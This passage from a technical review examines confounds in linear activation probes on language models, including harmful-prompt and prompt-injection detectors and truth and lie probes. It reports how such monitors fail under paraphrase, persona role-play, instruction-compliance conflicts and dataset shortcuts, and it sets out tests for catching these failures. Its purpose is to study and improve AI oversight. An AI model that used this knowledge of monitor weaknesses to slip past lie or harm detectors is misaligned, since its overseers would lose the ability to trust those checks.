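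With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction raised it to 0.583, so the topic contamination explains the loss. The experiment measured only steering, so it doesn't show how much the skew would harm a mean-difference detector's performance.

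The best-known evidence on harmful prompts comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used support vector machines, another kind of trained classifier, on the last token's activation in the last layer. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. Across seven models, probes trained on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions recognized only 0% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench prompts as malicious.

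The probes may still have carried information about harm despite these low rates, which depend on a fixed threshold. If every score on a new collection shifts down, a probe can miss all the harmful prompts and still rank them above harmless ones. In Llorente-Saguer's experiment, a direction trained on AdvBench and Alpaca kept an AUROC of 0.96 on HarmBench. The studies also differ in models, layers and pooling, so the threshold may explain only part of the contrast. Another possible cause is the low-scoring probes' training data, in which the harmful examples were questions and the harmless ones were instructions. Those probes could have learned to treat instructions as harmless, and AdvBench consists of instructions.

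Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace dangerous terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the prompts' structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also used GPT-4o to paraphrase these cleaned prompts, which changed their structure. Both versions are harmless, so a good detector should flag neither. The table gives results for probes whose harmless training examples came from Alpaca.

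| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts flagged | Paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b, AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b, HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

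The probes flagged most of the cleaned prompts, so they depended more on how the requests were phrased than on whether the topic was dangerous. The drop after paraphrasing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4o's rewriting might make any prompt look harmless to the probes. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts the same way would test this. If the probes stopped flagging those too, the rewriting would be responsible for the drop.

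Vocabulary also affected the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. In Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on cleaned prompts, with accuracies of about 23% to 30%. The study didn't test mean differences, so applying its results to them is an inference. Consistent differences in phrasing would enter d in the same way, and mean-difference probes with a fixed threshold would also be vulnerable to shifts in the scores.

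One remedy is to match the classes before training. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) built a dataset for detecting prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an AI system's instructions. He divided it into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages, and filled 31 of them with both attacks and harmless texts. Within each cell, he matched the two classes on format, topic and approximate length. English makes up about 75% of both classes, so its effect would nearly cancel out in a mean difference between them.

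Corll's detector is a linear support vector machine that reads short sequences of characters rather than a language model's activations, so its results apply to both kinds of activation probe only by analogy. In an experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, he mixed matched and unmatched training data in different proportions. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.837 with only matched data and 0.788 with only unmatched data. Detectors trained on poorly matched data tended to rely on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password", while those trained on matched data relied more on phrases that try to override instructions.

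On 524 held-out texts, the final detector caught 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 11% of harmless texts. On 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks, it raised false alarms on 51.9%. Matching the attack and harmless texts on language, format, topic and length doesn't separate making an attack from quoting one, so the harmless class also needs texts that contain the attackers' phrases.

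## Familiarity, likelihood and compliance as confounds in truth and lie probes

Truth and lie probes have three main confounds. True statements tend to resemble a model's training text more closely than false ones do (familiarity), the model tends to give them a higher probability (likelihood), and they are usually what the instructions call for (compliance). These confounds are harder to remove than a full stop, which researchers can strip from every prompt without changing what the prompts ask for. Changing any of the three means changing the statement or the prompt around it.

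A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and developers train chat models to follow instructions, so the activations almost certainly carry information about both likelihood and compliance. If true statements average higher on either property, that property adds a term to the mean difference d. A classifier that only counts words in the reply won't reveal the problem, because the same reply can be probable and compliant after one prompt but improbable and non-compliant after another. Either property can overlap almost completely with truth, as text probability did in the Spanish statements that Marks and Tegmark used for steering.

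### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well truth probes work on statements that look less and less like training text. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which for a statement of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In a model family with public training data, perplexity was lower for statements whose word sequences appear more often in those data, with a correlation of −0.69 across versions of one dataset.

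The researchers took true and false statements from four datasets and rewrote them with typos, stray punctuation or inverted "Yoda" word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so the results don't measure how well a fixed probe transfers. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements in their original wording, three methods each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96: a linear probe, a small neural-network probe, and asking the model whether the statement was correct. All three scores fell as the statements' perplexity rose. The neural-network probe's score also fell on the other three datasets, and the decline was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and slight in the smallest Gemma model.

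Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to particular wordings, but the same decline could appear if the probes measured familiarity instead of truth. Suppose familiarity averages 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A probe that measures only familiarity then has an AUROC of 0.76. If typos make all the statements unfamiliar and shrink the gap between the classes to 0.2, the AUROC falls to 0.56, even after the probe is retrained. The study averages perplexity over true and false statements together, so its curves can't distinguish the two explanations. The gap in perplexity between true and false statements within each version would be more informative.

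Missing facts don't explain the decline. When the researchers kept only the exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording, AUROC was higher but fell about as fast. The probe separated true from false statements less well after rewording, even for facts the model could use in the original wording. Some of the decline may come from the procedure. The researchers chose each probe's layer using the original wording and read only the final token, and a typo can damage the name that makes a statement true.

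Perplexity also only partly explains the drops in AUROC. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more than most other rewrites, and probes were sometimes more robust on exam topics with higher perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained activation probes. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards, as an earlier example showed, but that error comes from the trained direction, because the activations still contain the information.

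The study didn't include a mean-difference probe. Retraining one on garbled text would shrink both the gap between the classes and any familiarity term in d.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe has no category for claims the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases. A statement is true for a model if the model's internal knowledge gives it enough support, and false if that knowledge gives enough support to its negation. If neither the statement nor its negation has enough support, the statement is neither true nor false for the model. To create such statements, they generated names that exist in neither reality nor fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

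A mean-difference probe gives every statement a score, but nothing in its training determines how it scores statements about invented names. In the earlier six-statement example, the first coordinate tracked truth and the second tracked familiar wording. True statements averaged (1, 1) and false ones (0, 0), so d was (1, 1) and the midpoint threshold was 1. Suppose a statement about an invented city has the activation (0.5, −2), halfway between true and false on the first coordinate and very unfamiliar on the second. Its score is −1.5, far below the false statements' average of 0, so the probe labels it false with more apparent confidence than it does a typical false statement. A probe that used only the first coordinate would score it at the midpoint between the classes.

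Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let their probe abstain. They compared each statement's score with the scores of known true and false statements, and counted the statement as neither unless exactly one label fitted well enough. On city statements in Llama-3-8B, the probe still gave most of the invented ones a confident label. The rule always treats a more extreme score as a better fit to the label on that side, so the probe can't abstain on an unfamiliar statement that scores far from the boundary. The probe also gave confident labels to tokens such as "the city of", before the sentence had claimed anything.

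Their version uses the discriminant direction S⁻¹d. The plain projection also places all statements on a single line, so it would probably have the same problem.

A probe trained on all three categories did much better across 16 models. Familiarity may explain part of this success, because every statement in the third category contains made-up names. The activations could differ between made-up and real names without representing a lack of support for a claim.

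The paper also argues that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of a single axis. Its evidence is that a probe trained to separate true statements from everything else and one trained to separate false statements from everything else had directions that were not exact opposites. This can happen even when truth and falsehood are perfectly opposed. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and statements about invented names (0, −3), with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average of the other two groups gives (1.5, 1.5) for "true" and (−1.5, 1.5) for "false". These directions are at right angles because both also separate real names from invented ones. The paper's probes were support vector machines, so their angles would differ, but the shared contrast with invented names could affect them in the same way.

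### Familiar fiction and invented names

Fiction helps to separate familiarity from truth, because a model's training data probably includes text about Bikini Bottom, a city that doesn't exist. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared real, fictional and invented statements in 21 models. They define familiarity as the likelihood that related claims or entities appeared in a model's training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they inferred familiarity from how they had built the statements, then checked it against the average probability the model gives to the tokens that name the entities.

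For city statements in Llama-3.3-70B, this average was 0.248 for true statements, 0.240 for false ones, 0.182 for fictional ones and 0.021 for invented ones. Familiarity by this measure differs greatly between real and invented names but barely between true and false statements. The true and false averages are probably close in large part because each group mixes affirmative and negated statements, so a familiar pair such as Surat and India can appear in a true statement and, with "not" added, in a false one. The gap could be much larger in datasets with only affirmative statements.

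The main experiment measured how much a truth probe changes when some of its training labels change. Dies and colleagues relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. They used the three-category method from *The Trilemma of Truth* as their trained probe and repeated the test with a mean-difference probe. The table gives the share of previously recognized truths that each probe stopped classifying as true, from counts pooled over all models.

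| Group relabelled as true | Trained probe, cities | Mean difference, cities | Trained probe, medicines | Mean difference, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, built from real names | 0.8% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Invented, built from fictional names | 0.9% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| All fictional | 2.2% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
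| Random activations | 1.9% | 40.0% | 3.1% | 53.5% |

With the mean-difference probe, invented statements caused more true statements to lose their "true" classification than fictional statements did, for both cities and medicines. With the trained probe, this held only for medicines, where random activations had as large an effect as invented statements. For cities, fictional statements had the larger effect. The evidence that unfamiliarity in particular destabilizes a trained probe is therefore weak.

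The mean difference is more fragile in most rows because every relabelled example shifts a class average, whatever it contains. Dies and colleagues therefore attribute its instability to the probe rather than the models. They say the probe can optionally be corrected for covariance, so the figures may not apply to the plain projection. The counts also depend on the threshold, which can move even if the direction hardly changes.

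Prompting had a much larger effect. The researchers put 100 statements from one group before a question about whether a real statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median model withdrew about half of its earlier "true" answers when the prompt contained invented statements and 27% when it contained fictional ones. Switching to "neither" counted as a withdrawal, so the meaningless statements may simply have made "neither" seem more likely to be correct.

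None of this directly shows whether an ordinary truth probe responds to familiarity. To test that, researchers could train a two-class probe on real statements and apply it to the other groups without retraining. If it consistently scored familiar fiction above invented names, familiarity would be a likely reason, because the statements in neither group are true.

### Lies told in character

A model can also say something false because it is playing a character who believes it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests lie probes on such statements, using 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's beliefs conflict with reality. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in character,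 giving 8,916 responses. The first author checked that the assistant's answers were correct and the characters' answers were incorrect.

The researchers tested nine linear probes from earlier work. Six use logistic regression, and one uses the main direction of variation among the differences within pairs. The other two subtract the activation of a single "yes" or "no" from that of the opposite answer, so they are mean differences with one example per class.

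Six of the nine probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But the prompt was a confound, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers under the same persona prompt. This removes the prompt as a cue and reverses two other cues, since the false answer is now the one the model would normally give under that prompt and the one that fits its instructions.

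Three further test sets each make a suspected confound point away from truth:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many wrong answers in a row, the model gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in all 100 pairs.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction.
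- For compliance, the prompt demands a format such as square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. Other items demand round brackets, so the bracket type alone doesn't reveal the label.

The table shows AUROCs for how well seven of the earlier probes and a new one rank true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The last three columns give results on the reversed test sets.

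| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
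| True and false replies in one context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts plus instruction-conflicting answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs for truth between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance test. Truth and compliance are always opposite in this test, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, mostly ranks answers backwards. With its sign flipped, it would score 0.804 under the original prompts and 0.044 on the compliance test, in line with the others.

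Likelihood probably doesn't explain these failures. An answer in the wrong format may be improbable as well as non-compliant, but the probes trained on simple facts and on "Did you lie?" scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and still failed on compliance. The low scores show that when format and truth conflict, breaking the format affects a probe's output more than being right does. The probes may still contain information about truth.

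A probe can also fail the compliance test but still work under a shared persona. The probe trained on true and false replies in one context had the lowest compliance score, yet its AUROC fell only from 0.906 to 0.901 when both answers shared a persona prompt. Breaking a bracket rule and stepping out of character both go against the system prompt, but they may affect the activations differently.

A control rules out the explanation that scores drop under a shared persona simply because probes fail whenever an answer appears under a prompt that didn't produce it. When the researchers placed both answers under the assistant prompt, seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. These high scores don't show that the probes detect truth, because the tested confounds again favour the true answer under the assistant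 prompt.

### Training on answers that break instructions

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts, their negations and a third group of questions. In the third group, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, for example by always answering "No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The training data include both answers, labeled by factual correctness. The wrong answer complies with the instruction and gets more than 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers, so likelihood and compliance are both negatively correlated with truth in these examples.

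The probe's perfect scores on the reversed test sets are weaker evidence than they seem, because von Klinski and colleagues built the training data to break these particular associations. They acknowledge that the success is unsurprising. The result under shared personas is more informative, because the training data contained no personas and the test answers are full sentences instead of single words. However, the test and the training questions still share an important feature, a system prompt that favours the false answer.

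The conflicting answers also account for only part of the improvement. The researchers started from a probe trained on plain factual sentences and changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Shared persona | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Facts in chat format, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
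| With conflicting answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain under shared personas came from reading the token that marks the end of the reply. The conflicting answers added another 0.09 under shared personas and produced almost all of the gain on compliance.

A mean-difference probe trained on the same mixture would probably benefit less, though the study didn't test one. In the facts and their negations, which make up two thirds of the data, true answers comply with the request to state a fact and false ones don't. If compliance is coded as 1 and non-compliance as −1, the difference in average compliance between true and false answers is 2 in these two thirds and −2 in the remaining third. The overall difference is (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.67, so d keeps a third of its original compliance term. Removing the term would require as many examples where truth and compliance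 conflict as examples where they agree. Logistic regression can reduce the weight on compliance further if the model represents truth clearly.

### Truth in a changing context

The compliance failures are less uniform in other models. The probe trained on replies in one context scored 0.989 on that test in Gemma 3, and the "Did you lie?" and "Are you a helpful AI?" probes scored 0.990 and 0.970 in Gemma 4. The single-pair mean differences are especially erratic. Under shared personas, the "helpful AI" direction had AUROCs of 0.325 in Llama, 0.116 in Gemma 3 and 0.916 in Gemma 4. With only one example per class, d contains every difference between one "yes" and one "no" in a particular prompt, including incidental differences that more examples could average out.

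In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversed tests with scores of at least 0.990. Its AUROC was 1.000 when each answer kept its own prompt but fell to 0.171 under a shared persona. The three tested confounds can't be the whole explanation, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that others remain to be found. One possibility is that the model stays in character for the follow-up question. A flat-earther who has just called the Earth flat would deny lying, and the probe's score comes from that denial. Nora's prompt wouldn't cause this problem because it leaves the model free to disagree with her.

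Other work also suggests that a truth direction depends on context. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues (2025) showed that models' representations of truth are sensitive to context, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026) showed that they can drift very far over a conversation. A mean difference computed from isolated statements captures none of this variation. The persona tests cover only single questions, so they may understate the drift in long conversations.

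In all three models, the new probe's lowest AUROC came from a fictional persona. For a British wizard in Gemma 3, it fell to 0.693 under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that training text describes fictional worlds so extensively and consistently that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

Whether a probe is wrong to follow the persona depends on what the probe is for. Under a common definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a committed flat-earther who calls the Earth flat isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues instead measure lies against the default assistant's beliefs, because false information can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.171 by their standard could be good at detecting statements that contradict the character's beliefs. If the assistant and the character always agree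 in the training data, the data can't determine whose beliefs the probe will track.

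## Tests that separate a concept from a dataset artifact

A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to a confound. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and define N the same way for a confound. A score of T ranks every positive text above every negative one. So does a score of T + 0.5N, because positive texts score at least 1 and negative ones at most 0.5. But T + 0.5N changes when only the confound changes. To tell the two scores apart, we need texts in which the concept and the confound vary separately, or some way of removing one of them.

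Most of the tests below can be run with the trained probe kept fixed, which shows what that probe responds to, or with a new probe trained on the altered data, which shows what the activations still contain. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on 14 system prompts. AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for retrained probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the fixed probe, so most of the spread came from retraining.

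### Predicting the label without activations

The test that takes the least compute is to train a classifier on the suspected confound alone, such as length, source or word counts, and compare its AUROC with the probe's on the same test texts. This classifier doesn't need a language model. A small gap, as with the sycophancy probes in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, is evidence against the probe, because the confound could explain most of its score. A large gap rules out only the features the classifier was trained on as explanations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found a large gap for sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts.

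A baseline with too little training data makes the probe look better than it is. In the same paper, a word-count classifier detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labelled texts and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, recommends running the same analysis on the control variables as on the real data, because a different method can miss a confound. That may not be enough for activation probes. Suppose half the lies have 10 tokens, half have 50, and all honest replies have 30. A linear classifier given only the token count can't separate the two classes, because both average 30 tokens. But a linear probe on the activations can separate them if the model represents "very short" and "very long" as separate features. A length baseline should therefore treat short, medium and long texts as separate categories.

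A confound can stand in for the label only if it predicts the label and can itself be predicted from the activations. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests both conditions for each of its confounds, sex and recruitment site. In data on malicious prompts, the source dataset can also meet both conditions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on activations to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was 89% accurate. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset often reveals the label.

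### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers can find out how much a probe depends on recognizing its training datasets by training it on all but one dataset, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin did this with logistic probes and 105,000 prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while testing on left-out datasets gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

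AUROC requires both classes, so it is undefined on a dataset that contains only attacks. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions for all left-out datasets. The pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes, so part of the drop could come from some probes giving higher scores overall than others. One-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, because it was 12.5 percentage points on the five mixed datasets that remained after Fomin excluded one that was 95% malicious.

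A drop in performance on the held-out dataset shows that the probe doesn't generalize well, but not why. The dataset may lack a shortcut that the probe relied on, or it may contain a kind of attack that was absent from the probe's training data. Good performance doesn't rule out a shortcut that all the datasets share. For example, if every harmful dataset has shorter prompts than every harmless one, holding one out won't reveal that the probe relies on prompt length.

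The test also doesn't provide a remedy. Fomin tried reweighting examples, adversarial training, and projecting out the directions that identify datasets, but none closed the gap. The directions that identify datasets partly overlapped with those that identify attacks, so removing the dataset directions could damage the attack directions.

### Crossing and reversing the confound

A more specific test requires texts for all four combinations of concept and confound, such as lies and honest replies both inside and outside role-play. If the probe ignores role-play, its score shouldn't predict role-play among lies alone or among honest replies alone. Klein measures this leak as

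½ Σₜ |AUROC(s → N | T = t) − 0.5|

where s is the score and the sum covers the two classes. The result runs from 0 to 0.5, and a large value counts against the probe. It isn't proof, though. If lies told in role-play are more blatant than other lies, a perfect deception probe could give them higher scores.

A reversed test set keeps only the two combinations in which concept and confound disagree. If a probe's AUROC on this set is below 0.5, the confound, or something that accompanies it, outweighs the concept in the probe's score. Most of the lie probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested with compliance as the confound scored below 0.5. A high AUROC isn't enough, because a score of −N, where N is the confound, ranks the reversed set perfectly without using the concept. The probe must also do well on ordinary data, where −N would fail.

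Klein also edited texts to change only the confound and measured how much the score changed. He divided that change by the gap between the two classes' average scores, so a value of 1 means changing the confound moves the score as much as changing the concept. For comparison, he made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms.

In one experiment, probes were trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, with gender matching occupation in 90% of the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Swapping the person's gender moved these probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between occupations. In restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments on food moved the "service" scores of equally accurate probes by 54% to 83%. Placebo edits produced median shifts of 1% to 6%.

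Choosing a probe by its AUROC on a reversed development set instead of an ordinary one lowered the average gender effect in Qwen from 0.22 to 0.13. Ordinary AUROC fell by only 0.001.

Even after balanced training, the editing test can give different results for mean-difference and logistic probes. Editing a balanced confound still changes the mean-difference score unless the confound's direction is perpendicular to d. If d equals the concept's direction and the confound's direction has the same length, the change in score, as a fraction of the class gap, equals the cosine between the two directions. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for food and service had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and Klein could predict the mean-difference probe's response to food edits with an average error of 0.11. This overlap affected logistic probes much less because they can learn a direction closer to perpendicular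 to the confound's.

A probe can pass these tests and still respond to a confound that nobody has identified. Edits can also change more than intended. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but may strengthen the opinion. Klein kept only the edits that two language-model judges accepted, which were 93% of the gender edits and 41% of the food edits.

### Random and shuffled labels

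*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe finds parts of speech in the activations or just learns the task. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. They call the difference in accuracy between real and random labels the probe's selectivity.

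| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network could memorize a random label for almost every word, so its accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence about the activations. Limiting the networks' size or penalizing large weights could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not consistently raise selectivity.

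Later work questioned what control-task accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorization, because a word like "love" always keeps the same label there, while in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

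For probes that classify whole texts, a simpler control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out texts. AUROC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher score suggests a mistake in the procedure, such as choosing the layer by its score on the test set. With 50 test texts per class, AUROC typically varies by about 0.06 by chance, so picking the best of many layers can produce a score well above 0.5 by chance alone.

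Held-out scores are necessary here because a probe can score well on its training texts even when the labels are random. A trained probe can fit random labels perfectly, as in the coin-flip example, and even a mean-difference probe scores well. Suppose activations vary equally in 200 directions and the training set has 50 texts per class with random labels. The class averages will differ by about √(2 × 200/50) = 2.8 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98 on the training texts.

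Shuffling the labels can't expose a confound, because it breaks their link with the confound as well as with the concept. A probe that reads only final punctuation could score 1 on the real labels and 0.5 on the shuffled ones. In an experiment with copied activations, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that copies from some positions in the text led to the right answer more often than copies from others. As a control, they shuffled labels only within each position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, so they had learned more than position.

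A deception study could shuffle labels separately among role-play replies and among all other replies. If every role-play reply were a lie and every other reply honest, shuffling would change no labels, and the control probe would match the real one exactly. This match would show that the data can't separate deception from role-play.

### The embedding layer and early checkpoints

One test is to train the same probe on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. If the probe works there, before the model has processed the text, the individual words may be enough to predict the label. The test needs mean pooling or something similar. With last-token pooling, prompts that end in the same token give the probe identical embeddings, so it scores 0.5 whatever the rest of the text contains.

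Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, ran the test on Gemma 3 1B. A sentiment probe was 100% accurate at the embedding layer, although none of the test adjectives appeared in the probe's training data. Positive adjectives have similar embeddings, so using different adjectives for training and testing did not remove the shortcut. A shuffled-label control did not reveal it.

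Leung then crossed adjectives with negation, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. Each word appeared equally often in both classes, so the two classes had essentially the same average embedding. Accuracy was 50% at the embedding layer and reached 100% by layer 8. Such a rise shows that the probe needs information the model computes from several words. That information may not be the intended concept, because a model must also combine words to represent format or compliance.

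An early training checkpoint provides a similar baseline. An exploratory study of harmfulness ran this test on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from the start of training to the final instruction-following version. At every checkpoint, the researchers recomputed the mean difference at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm, subtracting the average activation on harmless Alpaca prompts from the average on harmful prompts.

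On new prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already very high near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned anything about harm. The researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary and scored them with the same directions. For some kinds of harm, AUROC at early checkpoints dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed close to 1 even before training, so the rewriting did not remove every shortcut.

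When the harmless test prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, as in Wang and colleagues' bread example, AUROC instead started near chance and generally rose with training. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts broke the match in structure, and early scores were high again. The mean difference in the trained model therefore seems to contain something that the untrained model lacked, but ordinary test data couldn't reveal it.

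A high score at an early checkpoint shows only that a shortcut exists. The final model's probe may use something else, so we still need to test that probe on the reversed set without refitting it.

### Removing the confound from the activations

Another approach is to predict each activation from the confound, subtract the prediction and train a new probe on what remains. For a balanced yes-or-no confound, EleutherAI shows that this moves each group's activations halfway towards the other group's mean. If the new probe scores near 0.5, researchers usually conclude that the original probe depended on the confound.

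That conclusion can be wrong, because the confound's mean difference contains part of the concept whenever the two are correlated. If the concept T and the confound N are each coded as 1 or −1 and have correlation r, subtracting the prediction from the confound changes the concept's contribution from T to T − rN. This shrinks the concept's mean difference by a factor of 1 − r². If the two agree in 90% of cases, r is 0.8 and 36% of the difference remains, and if they always agree, none of it does.

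Suppose a coordinate responds only to the concept, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and has an AUROC of 0.92. Regressing out a confound that agrees with the concept 90% of the time lowers the AUROC to 0.67, even though the coordinate does not respond to the confound.

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) erases the person's identity from representations of brain recordings. In the extreme case, where a person's diagnosis never changes between recordings, this necessarily erases diagnosis too, so the paper treats the effect on the diagnosis probe as undefined. Sahoo and colleagues had the same problem when they regressed out the source of their reasoning questions.

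A better method estimates the confound's mean difference while holding the concept fixed. For example, the average activation of lies outside role-play can be subtracted from that of lies inside it, and likewise for honest replies. Projecting out these two directions removes role-play's contribution without removing the whole difference between lies and honest replies. This requires examples of both lies and honest replies, inside and outside role-play. In Klein's biographies, a logistic probe trained after such a projection had an AUROC equivalent to an ordinary probe's, but swapping gender moved its score by 7% of the gap between occupations, compared with 22% for the ordinary probe.

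Remaining sensitivity can come from errors in estimating the directions. A logistic probe can amplify any small difference that remains by giving it larger weights, while a mean-difference probe keeps it small. Both probes need testing on separate data. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* found that fitting the confound regression only on the training folds estimated performance on new data better than fitting it on the whole dataset. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) goes further, using separate texts to find the directions, train the probe and test it.

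The new probe should also be linear. EleutherAI warns that editing each example using its true label can leave nonlinear traces of that label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained on data edited this way often recovered the label better than networks trained on the original data.

### Adding and removing the direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to change the model's output. The test compares how often the behaviour occurs when the probe's direction is added with how often it occurs when random directions of the same length are added. If the random directions work as well, the result counts against the probe's direction. Sahoo and colleagues calculate p = (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k of n random directions do at least as well as the probe's, so with 20 random directions p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.05. Passing the test doesn't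 show that the model normally uses the direction or that the direction contains only the concept.

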